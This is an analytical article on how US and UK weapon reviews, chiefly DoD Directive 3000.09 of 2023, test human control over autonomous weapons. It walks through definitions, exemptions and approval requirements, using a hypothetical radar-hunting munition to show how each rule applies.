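# Government reviews of autonomous weapons and what they test about human control

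## Weapon reviews and the question of human control

A weapon review is how a government decides whether its armed forces may develop, buy or use a new weapon. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, have added to these reviews the question of whether a person still controls the use of force. The review rules are among the most concrete things governments have written on that question, and readers often read them as a checklist for human control.

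Officers inside the Pentagon have made the same assumption. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in its counter-drone office, said that US policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal force against people. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quoted both men in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2022) and pointed out that no US defence policy contains such a rule. Official assurances have reinforced the impression that one exists. In June 2026 a Bloomberg story, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quoted a Pentagon official who said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".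 The story also disclosed new targeting doctrine, which says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The official was describing present practice and the doctrine a possible future, so the two need not conflict, but neither specifies what a weapon must demonstrate before it is fielded.

### Four documents

Four public documents matter most here. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) ("the directive") took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a November 2012 version. It binds the department's own organisations, including the military services, combatant commands and defence agencies.

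The British counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, whose first part dates from November 2024. All ministry staff must apply it at every stage of a system's life. Besides weapons, it also covers surveillance software and personnel tools.

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to Vergun's Pentagon news report, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The declaration addresses only the states that endorse it and lists what they "should" do.

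According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The principles are political commitments by the alliance and its members. A NATO review board has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days and a review of it every year. The Pentagon has not yet published a new version, so outsiders can examine only the 2023 version.

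### Legal review, technical testing and policy approval

The word "review" covers three procedures with different questions and different people in charge.

A *legal review* determines whether a state may lawfully use a weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts this among the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime. Most states are party to the Protocol, and some that are not also run such reviews, according to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The United States, which never ratified the Protocol, is one of them, and the directive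 requires a legal review of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Each state decides how to conduct its reviews, and the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reports that only a few countries are known to have a formal mechanism. Article 36 does not mention human control, and lawyers consider it in a review only so far as they believe the law requires it.

*Technical testing* shows what the weapon does. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. The UK Ministry of Defence summarises the two as "did we build it right" and "did we build the right thing". The US directive calls for both, and for trials under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Tests can establish how often a weapon errs, but not whether the state should accept that error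 rate.

That question belongs to *policy approval*, in which senior officials decide whether the state wants this weapon on these terms. In the US senior review, for example, three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They draw on the lawyers' opinion and the test results, but they can still reject a lawful weapon that performs well in trials.

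### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them ("select and engage" them, in the directive's words) with no more input from its operator. Only selection and engagement count, so a hypersonic missile is not autonomous in this sense merely because it optimises its own flight path. A weapon can qualify without machine learning. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone several decades old. According to CSIS, the Harpy in its autonomous mode circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radio emissions it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on a match and attacks. A more recent but less certain example is Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February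 2025. It can reportedly use AI to find and strike targets without a link to an operator.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only targets that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, the pilot picks an aircraft and the missile tracks it on its own. Semi-autonomous weapons may also identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

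The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, which makes the boundary less clear. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not, because it is a class whose members nobody has picked out. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case that the directive leaves open. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether the commander's selection still covers them.

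Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that an operator can watch and stop before an engagement does unacceptable damage. They do not need the operator's approval to fire. Missile defences often work like this, since an incoming salvo may leave a crew no time to approve each shot. Participants in the debate informally describe the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon as "in the loop" and the supervisor of an autonomous one as "on the loop".

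The same hardware can be an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on how it is operated. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The drone could then run as an autonomous weapon but is operated by choice as a semi-autonomous one. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous for approval purposes.

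### An example munition

A commander sends a hypothetical munition, similar to the Harpy but more tightly restricted, to an area of 10 km by 10 km, about the size of Paris. For 30 minutes it searches for air-defence radars and attacks any it finds without further approval. Its operator can abort the attack as long as the radio link works.

The munition is autonomous because people have chosen the place, the time and the class of target, air-defence radars, but not the specific radar. It is less clear whether it is also operator-supervised. The definition requires that operators be able to terminate engagements even when the weapon system fails, and the U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The abort command depends on the link that an air-defence unit under attack has most reason to jam. On a strict reading, then, the munition does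 not qualify as operator-supervised, even though an operator can abort an attack while the link works.

### Criterion, evidence and threshold

Any review has three elements: a criterion that developers must meet, the evidence they present to show that they meet it, and a threshold for how much evidence is enough.

Suppose the criterion is that the munition must rarely cause an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that its commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The developers fly it 100 times against a mixture of military radars and civilian transmitters, and in two flights it homes in on a civilian one. (The figures are invented.) Two boards could apply the same criterion to the same test report and still disagree about whether the munition passes, because one might focus on the 98 correct flights in 100 and the other on the prospect of an attack on an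 airport's radar once in every 50 flights.

Because 100 flights are a small sample, a usable threshold here needs both a maximum error rate and a confidence level. Two errors in 100 flights are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true error rate of about 0.2 to 7 percent. The munition would therefore fail a rule of "below 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence", despite its observed rate of 2 percent, but would pass a rule of "below 10 percent" at the same confidence level.

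A list of criteria without thresholds is weaker than a checklist. A pilot's checklist works because two people who look at the same gauge will tick the same box. When the item is "failures are acceptably rare", the tick records a judgement, and someone who sees only the tick cannot tell how strict that judgement was. Reviewers can also apply a lower standard to the next weapon, or when they are in a hurry, without any change to the written rules.

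The US directive's standards are largely unquantified. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and the criteria for senior approval contain no figures. The directive assigns one under secretary to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but does not supply them itself. JSP 936 goes somewhat further. It requires each project to define performance targets for the AI in its operating context and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. But the UK Ministry of Defence declines to provide a scale of dependability and lets "risk owners", the people who answer for the risk, decide whether the evidence is adequate, so in practice each programme sets its own standard.

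This vagueness is partly defensible. The US mission to the United Nations argued in 2016 that the right level of human judgment changes with the weapon's environment, and the British text similarly says that what "good" looks like varies with use. An error rate that is tolerable for a gun defending a warship in open sea may be intolerable over a town. This is a sound argument against using a single number for all weapons, but a review could still require a number for each weapon, fixed before the trials begin.

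### What a passed review would have to show

The inference from "this weapon passed its review" to "people control this weapon" needs several premises that usually go unstated. A passed review shows human control only if:

1. the review covers the systems that matter;
2. its criteria track control;
3. the evidence is strong enough;
4. the approved conditions hold in use;
5. someone outside the programme can check the result.

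The premises can fail separately. Suppose the example munition passes its review, but a separate, unreviewed program proposed the search area and the commander accepted it on sight. The first premise is then doubtful, however good the munition's own review was. The third premise fails if all the trials took place over empty desert and the unit then fires the weapon at a coast crowded with ships' radars. If the unit also extends the search from 30 minutes to two hours, the fourth premise fails too, because the approval was for a different use.

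The second premise is easy to accept too quickly because reliability resembles control, but a weapon can have one without the other. When the US directive first appeared in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its stated purpose was to minimise failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". This is a reasonable safety aim, but a munition could strike only enemy radars and still be impossible to call back once the commander learns that a truce has begun. Another might have a faultless abort command but pick the wrong target one time in five. A review that measured only targeting errors would rate the first munition higher, without testing whether the commander could call off an attack.

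A weapon can be under excellent human control even if its entire review file is classified, and one might raise this as an objection to the fifth premise. But then only people with access to the file can use the review to confirm that control. The legislators, allies and citizens who are asking for assurance have only the government's word that a review took place and that the weapon passed.

If a premise of the argument fails, passing the review is not evidence for or against human control of the weapon. The weapon may still be under control, because a careful commander may supply what the review missed.

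## Which weapons the US review covers

Outsiders can learn something about human control from a senior review only for the weapons that go through one, and many weapons with autonomous functions never do. Under the directive in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a programme office checks whether the directive applies to its system, then whether the system is an autonomous weapon, and then whether one of four exemptions covers its intended use. Three top officials review the autonomous weapons that are not exempt.

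The directive sets no requirements for systems outside its scope. If a weapon is covered but exempt from the senior review, the service that buys it must still test it, train its operators, obtain a legal review and design it to allow appropriate levels of human judgment, the general standard for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### Systems outside the directive

Paragraph 1.1.b excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (such as by wire or laser), mines, unexploded ordnance, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

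Some of these exclusions are easy to understand. An unguided shell cannot select a target, and the operator of a hand-steered missile chooses its target. Excluding mines is harder to justify in this way, because a mine goes off without any human decision at the moment of attack. The directive gives no reason for excluding them.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the 2023 text came out, said cyber systems were excluded because several other policies already govern them and the department saw no need to add a requirement here (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*). His remarks don't address whether a person has to choose what a cyber weapon attacks.

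The review does not cover unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones, as Paul Scharre pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An unarmed drone is excluded even if it finds the targets that an armed aircraft then attacks. Targeting software that is not itself a weapon is also excluded.

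Early research is also exempt from review. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense (2023) described as laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. The duty to seek approval begins with "formal development", which means Milestone B (the decision to start full engineering work) for a major programme and the end of the preliminary design phase for others. A laboratory can therefore build and fly an autonomous weapon without asking the three officials, but it needs their approval to give the prototype to a unit for operational use, because "fielding" includes prototypes and applies whichever purchasing route the programme took.

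Horowitz added that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. It requires approval for any weapon not covered by an exclusion or exemption.

### The duty to review and the four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.c requires the senior review for autonomous weapons, "including weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", so a single autonomous mode is enough to require it. Scharre's examples are the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air-defence system, which crews can run at several levels of autonomy. Without this rule, a service could classify such a system by the mode its crews normally use. The requirement also applies to an older, non-autonomous weapon that an upgrade makes autonomous.

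Paragraph 1.2.d then exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous ones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft against attacks that leave little time to react or that come in overwhelming numbers, provided they target only materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against materiel;
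- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

"Materiel" is the military's word for equipment as opposed to people. Scharre counts aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as materiel targets. Many aircraft and vehicles have crews, so although the restriction to materiel targets bars an exempt weapon from targeting people as such, it may still kill the people inside what it hits.

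The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had narrower exemptions. It exempted supervised weapons from review only if they protected a "manned" installation or were on board the "manned" platform they protected. Scharre explained that this proximity gave people physical control over the weapon, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the people it protects.

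The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is entirely new. Scharre noticed that it lacks a limit that applies to crewed sites, where the weapon must be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon guarding a drone need only be "defending" it. That plainly includes shooting down a missile heading for the drone, but it is unclear from the wording whether it includes destroying a launcher that might fire one.

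The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. That is true of a robot that, under an operator's supervision, shoots at drones attacking it. A robot meant to select enemy soldiers as targets still needs senior review.

The 2023 text also dropped a 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to start choosing their own targets when communications failed. Part of that protection remains, because a weapon designed to go on alone after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so needs review. But weapons meant to stay semi-autonomous no longer face a specific design requirement for lost communications, only the general duty to minimise failures, including communication failures.

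Horowitz described the revision as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", which is fair for most of it. The wider exemptions are more than that, because they let certain weapons skip a review they would previously have needed. The practical argument for them supports letting a weapon fire on its own, but it does not show that senior officials have no need to look at the design beforehand. The argument is that a navy cannot keep a sailor beside every gun on vessels with no crew, and that an incoming missile leaves the same few seconds whether or not anyone is on board.

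### Changes that send a weapon back

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review, before formal development and again before fielding, if it differs substantially from the approved version in its algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets, or expected adversary countermeasures. Scharre called the addition of this requirement "particularly consequential".

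The radar-hunting example munition shows what each change might mean. Engineers could replace the software that recognises radar signals. The service could assign the munition to patrols over its own border instead of strikes on enemy territory, send it to a crowded coast instead of a desert, or add communications jammers to its target list. Or the enemy could begin to use decoys that transmit like radars. Only the new software is a change within the munition's existing functions. The patrols, the coast and the decoys might not change the munition at all. The rule refers to "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons, and an unchanged munition in a new place is not obviously a modified version. Commanders have a separate duty to use weapons consistently with their approval, which covers some of that gap.

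Machine learning makes the algorithm trigger difficult to apply. In 2022, before the rewrite, Gregory Allen of CSIS asked whether developers would have to repeat the senior review every time they retrained a model on new data to suit a changed environment. He warned that such a requirement could accidentally make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. He proposed that the officials approve the process for producing training data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would require another review. He compared this to how the car industry handles software updates and safety.

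The 2023 directive includes the idea of a substantial difference but not Allen's procedure. It also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, so the department evidently expects frequent updates. Each update may be too small to count as substantial. Under the directive's wording, a new version should be compared with the one officials approved rather than the previous one, so twenty small updates should be judged by their combined effect. Someone has to track that effect, and the directive sets no figure at which it becomes substantial.

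### The record of an exemption

Before 2023 a programme could move through the purchasing system without anyone asking whether it needed senior review. The under secretary for acquisition must now ensure that the department's purchasing guidance requires a record whenever a programme decides that its weapon is exempt, a remedy Scharre described as a box to check. The record "should" be made before formal development and again before fielding, whatever route the programme takes. The second check ought therefore to catch a weapon that began as purely defensive but gained an attack role during development.

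The rule makes it harder to overlook the question of whether a weapon needs review, but it does less to prevent a wrong answer. The directive does not require the three senior officials to confirm an exemption, and the working group that supports them advises on whether a weapon needs review only when a service or agency asks. The required record also covers only exemptions. If a programme concludes that its product is outside the directive because it is not a weapon system, this paragraph of the directive does not require it to write down why.

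### Four weapons in the filter

The *example munition* is armed, guided and autonomous, so the directive applies and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not. The exemption for non-lethal force does not apply because the munition uses explosives, and the exemption for defensive weapons does not apply because it attacks rather than defends a crewed base or platform. It therefore needs senior review twice. Even if a service argued that destroying radars defends drones that will fly through the area later, the munition would also have to be operator-supervised to be exempt, and on a strict reading it is not.

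A homing missile fired at a target the operator chose is semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt from the review as long as it has no autonomous mode. This includes missiles that find their target only after launch. For these, the definition relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only targets the operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The missile's classification therefore depends partly on how crews fire it. A missile launched towards a stretch of sea where an enemy ship is sailing alone will probably find that ship, but the same missile launched into a busy strait may find another.

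A ship-defence system with an automatic mode can fire at incoming missiles without approval for each shot. That mode makes the whole system autonomous, even if the crew rarely uses it. The system is still exempt from the review if an operator on board can stop it, it engages only materiel, and it is meant for local defence of the crewed ship against fast or massed attacks. If the navy intended to use the same mode to attack distant ships, it would have to seek approval.

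Under the 2012 directive, putting the same system on an uncrewed vessel needed senior approval. Scharre reads the 2023 text as now allowing the department to put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without any special approval. The word "supervised" matters more here than on the crewed ship, because the supervisor is at the far end of a communications link and nobody on board can cut the power. On a strict reading, a vessel that kept firing after jamming had cut the link would not be operator-supervised, and the exemption would not apply.

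| Weapon | Classification | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example munition | Autonomous | Senior review | Senior review |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Exempt |
| Ship defence with an automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt | Exempt |
| Same system on an uncrewed vessel | Operator-supervised autonomous, if operators can reliably stop it | Senior review | Exempt, on the same condition |

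### What counts as selecting a target

All four results depend on who selects the target, but the directive's definition of selection is open to interpretation. The 2012 glossary defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 glossary defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination is a decision, but identification could mean only recognising something. Suppose software marks five vehicles on a screen as enemy tanks and an operator approves an attack on one. The operator selected the target under the 2012 wording, but one might argue that the software did under the 2023 wording, because it identified the vehicle as a tank.

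The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon probably rules out that argument, because it lets a weapon identify "potential" targets but leaves the choice among them to the operator. But it doesn't specify how much the operator must know or do for the decision to be theirs, so approving a marked tank after two seconds counts the same as approving it after studying it for ten minutes.

CNAS (2021) described guided munitions that attack a group of targets in two stages. An operator selects a concentrated group of targets, and a carrier missile releases smaller munitions over it. Each of these then selects and engages one target in the group without human intervention. On its own, the definition of an autonomous weapon fits these munitions exactly, but they count as semi-autonomous under the directive because an operator selected the group. In effect, the directive lets a machine choose among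 the members of a group if a person has chosen the group.

The larger and looser the target group, the less the operator has chosen. Scharre therefore considered the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. The definition excludes general classes of target, so a military service cannot call the example munition semi-autonomous just because its operator "selected" air-defence radars. It sets no limit on a group's size, the distance between its members, or the time since anyone last saw them together.

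### Intended use and actual capability

The word "intended" appears in both the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and the terms of the exemptions, so a weapon's classification depends on its planned use as well as on what it can do. In a 2026 Just Security critique of the definitions, Noah Tan observed that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

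The directive's flow chart adds to the uncertainty. Under the main text, a semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption if it has any mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. The chart's test is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. The two tests agree for most weapons, but a drone with a working autonomous mode that the service promises never to use fails the test in the text and could pass the one in the chart. The text is the better guide, since the chart's stated purpose is only to illustrate the process and help readers decide.

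The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows that a weapon may be used differently from how its maker intended. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator performs its strikes. According to a 2021 United Nations report that Tan discusses, Libyan government forces may have used it to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. The US directive does not govern a Turkish drone in Libya, but reviewers who classified the Kargu-2 by its manufacturer's stated purpose would have exempted it and had no reason to examine the use that later caused the controversy.

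Defining the review's scope by what a weapon can do, rather than what it is intended to do, could cover too many weapons. Almost any homing missile can attack a target that nobody selected if a crew fires it carelessly enough. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likened semi-autonomous weapons to "the precision-guided weapons of today". Under a strict capability test, three of the department's most senior officials could have to review many of these ordinary weapons, which would leave them less time for the weapons that raise new questions.

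Intended use is therefore a defensible test for deciding which weapons to review, provided that a change in intended use reopens the decision. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. This rule gives stronger protection when a new mode requires new hardware than when it requires a software setting, which a unit can change quickly and outsiders cannot see.

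### Whether to change the definitions

Despite his criticisms, Tan does not want the definitions replaced. He asks the Pentagon to say how tightly bounded a target group must be, using the example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. If the swarm searches for the individual tanks, he says, this arguably breaks the link to the human judgment behind the original selection and makes it unclear whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible for an unlawful strike. He also wants the terms to account for systems in which autonomy is spread across a network of software and platforms. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further and would count the software that commands a munition as an autonomous weapon in its own right.

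In 2022, Allen argued for keeping the definitions. The Pentagon had not yet defined a specific target group, so he was not answering Tan. He argued that the threshold is in the right place because it depends on selecting and engaging targets, not on any particular technology. A definition built around machine learning, for example, would miss the Harpy. He saw no need for a broad rewrite and noted that the congressionally chartered National Security Commission on AI had reached the same view. The 2023 revision was largely consistent with his view. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, found that the revision kept the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon, except that it removed "human" before "operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the deletion does not change the meaning.

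Keeping the US wording stable has some value because international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and new American terms would give negotiators and allies another set of definitions to reconcile. But stable wording is of limited use to a programme office if two careful readers can apply it to the same drone swarm and disagree about whether the swarm needs senior review.

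Allen and Tan disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Allen proposed a policy handbook to explain which weapons need review, and it could include the kind of clarification Tan wants without changing the core definitions. For the scattered tanks, the handbook could state how long after the last sighting, and over how wide an area, a formation still counts as the group the operator selected.

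## The two approvals in the US senior review

Section 4 of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lists what the three senior officials must verify at each of their two approvals of a non-exempt autonomous weapon. This list is the closest thing to a checklist for human control in American policy on autonomous weapons.

### From request to decision

The organisation responsible for the weapon submits the request through the secretary of a military department, the commander of US Special Operations Command, or the director of a defence agency or field activity. These officials should already have screened the weapon, because the directive lets them support only systems that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with its standards. The request goes to the under secretary for policy, marked for the head of the Emerging Capabilities Policy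 Office. The 2012 directive did not specify where to send requests. Scharre (2023) recalled in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the new directive, that it had been unclear how to start a review, or even where to ask whether a weapon needed one.

The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the officials who decide. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair and approves its charter. Its other members represent the under secretaries for research and engineering and for acquisition and sustainment, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Staff. All members must be federal employees or serving military personnel.

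The group has no vote, so the department's chief operational tester and its lawyers, who are represented in it, cannot use it to block a weapon. Services can also ask the group to help them find and fix problems that might come up in a review. This may help a programme avoid a late refusal, but it also means people who helped prepare a case may later advise the officials judging it.

Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. All three officials must approve at each stage, unless the deputy secretary waives the review in an urgent case. Under the 2012 text, a single under secretary for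 acquisition, technology and logistics signed at both stages, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs signed instead of the vice chairman. The department split that under secretary's job in two in 2018, and under the 2023 rewrite each of the two successors signs at only one stage.

The directive sets no deadline for either decision. A weapon that the department both develops and fields needs both approvals. The directive's wording suggests that a weapon bought ready-made would need only the fielding approval, since the department would have no formal development to approve.

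### What the officials must verify

The directive lists seven numbered requirements for each approval. Two of the fielding requirements have two parts, which the table shows separately. The directive does not label the kind of evidence each requirement calls for, so the third column is an inference from the wording. A "signed statement" is an assurance that an arrangement exists or that people will follow a rule, where the requirement names no test to support it.

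| Approval | What the officials must verify | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, given how the force expects to plan and use the weapon | Design feature | None beyond "appropriate" |
| Development | The design completes engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match commanders' and operators' intentions, or else stops or obtains further operator input | Design feature | No fixed limit; users' intentions set it |
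| Development | The design and the concept of employment together account for risks to non-targets | Design feature | None |
| Development | The design, including safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures, minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Design feature | "Acceptable levels" of unintended engagements |
| Development | Plans exist for verification, validation and testing to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Plan | A "sufficient standard" that reflects the possible harm |
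| Development | For weapons with AI, plans exist to ensure consistency with the department's AI ethical principles and responsible AI strategy | Plan | None |
| Development | Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | Legal opinion | Completion |
| Fielding | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interfaces, doctrine, procedures and training allow appropriate human judgment and careful, lawful use | Test result | None beyond "appropriate" |
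| Fielding | Developers have built in safety, anti-tamper, resilience and cybersecurity measures to minimise failures | Design feature | "Acceptable levels" of unintended engagements |
| Fielding | A monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures | Signed statement | None |
| Fielding | Verification, validation and testing assess performance, reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Test result | Reflects the possible harm; no figure |
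| Fielding | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time | Test result | "Sufficient rapidity" |
| Fielding | Adequate training, procedures and doctrine are available, periodically reviewed and in use, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do | Signed statement | None beyond "adequate" |
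| Fielding | Trained operators can readily understand the design and interfaces, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off | Design feature | "Readily understandable" |
| Fielding | For weapons with AI, its deployment and use will be consistent with the AI ethical principles and responsible AI strategy | Signed statement | None |
| Fielding | Lawyers have completed a legal review | Legal opinion | Completion |

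None of the development requirements calls for a test result. There is little to test at that stage, so the officials judge a design, a concept for using it and promises about later trials. The fielding approval requires evidence about the weapon's behaviour.

Performance testing must "assess" reliability under realistic conditions, but this requirement does not make any particular result a condition of approval. If the example munition attacked a civilian radar in 2 of its 100 trial flights, a full report of those flights would satisfy the requirement, and so would an equally full report of 20 such errors. The officials could still reject the weapon under the separate requirement to minimise failures, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as "acceptable".

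Only the two legal requirements have a threshold that all readers would apply the same way, because lawyers either have or have not completed a review. A completed review would meet the literal wording even if it found the weapon unlawful, but a rule that applies earlier in the process excludes such weapons by allowing services to support only lawful ones.

Two development requirements that bear closely on human control have no direct counterpart at fielding. One covers limits on time and area, and the other covers risks to non-targets. For the example munition, the officials who approve development must check that the design confines the search to the 10 km by 10 km box and to 30 minutes. They must also check what happens if it cannot finish within those limits. The enemy may have jammed the link to the operator, so the munition has to be able to end the attack without further input. The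 fielding list does not include either limit. The directive's general policy does require testing, training and doctrine to provide confidence that a weapon stays within such limits, so a proper test programme should cover them. But if the munition drifted out of its box whenever someone interfered with its satellite navigation, the fielding officials would have to find that in the general test results, because their own list does not require them to check for it.

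### What a signed statement is worth

Before fielding, the officials must verify that the use of a weapon's AI "will be consistent" with the department's principles and strategy. They must therefore predict how units that do not yet have the weapon will use it. This requirement does not apply to every weapon in the review, since some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted a defence official making that point when the new text came out. The example munition, which compares signals with a stored library, might be exempt from both AI requirements, depending on whether the department counts such matching as AI.

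An audit published on 14 October 2026 gives some idea of how reliable such assurances might be. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different Pentagon AI project. The projects included weapons and tools that identify targets or process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six responsible AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division responsible for education on the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

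The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets are guidance rather than rules, and the news report does not identify any of the ten as a weapon that went through senior review. Still, the directive requires a monitoring regime to be in place before fielding, and an official who signs that one is in place relies on programme staff to know whether it is.

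### What changed in 2023

The list grew from five requirements to seven for development and from six to seven for fielding. Scharre welcomed the new requirement on risks to non-targets, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. He also approved of adding the weapon's expected use to the human-judgment requirement, since how a force uses a weapon can affect its safety and lawfulness. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" did not change. The United States had built its position at the United Nations around that wording, and Scharre wrote that altering it would have been very significant.

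The general policy for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons once required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated. It now requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre called this a softer requirement, and the wording is softer. It is also more realistic, because no number of trial flights can ensure that a weapon will work as anticipated in a situation nobody has tried. But the directive does not state how much confidence is sufficient.

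The verb for the officials' own duty changed similarly, from "shall ensure" that a weapon meets the list in the 2012 Department of Defense text to "will verify" it in the 2023 text. An official who checks properly has fulfilled a duty to verify, even if the weapon turns out not to meet the list, but would be answerable for that failure under a duty to ensure.

Limits on where a weapon may operate became stricter. The old text required weapons to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions, and the new one adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Scharre correctly concluded that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, but the text does not cap the size of the area or the length of the search. If a commander intended the example munition to search an entire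 coastline for six hours, a munition that stayed within those limits would comply.

The 2023 text also requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Scharre attributed this requirement to deep learning, which took off in the same year as the first directive and whose systems are often hard to interpret. Neither approval list repeats the words "auditable" or "explainable". For weapons with AI, the department's five AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, cover the idea by requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" covers methods and data that people can audit. "Governable" is closest to human control because it requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. According to Scharre, it was unclear before 2023 how these principles related to the directive.

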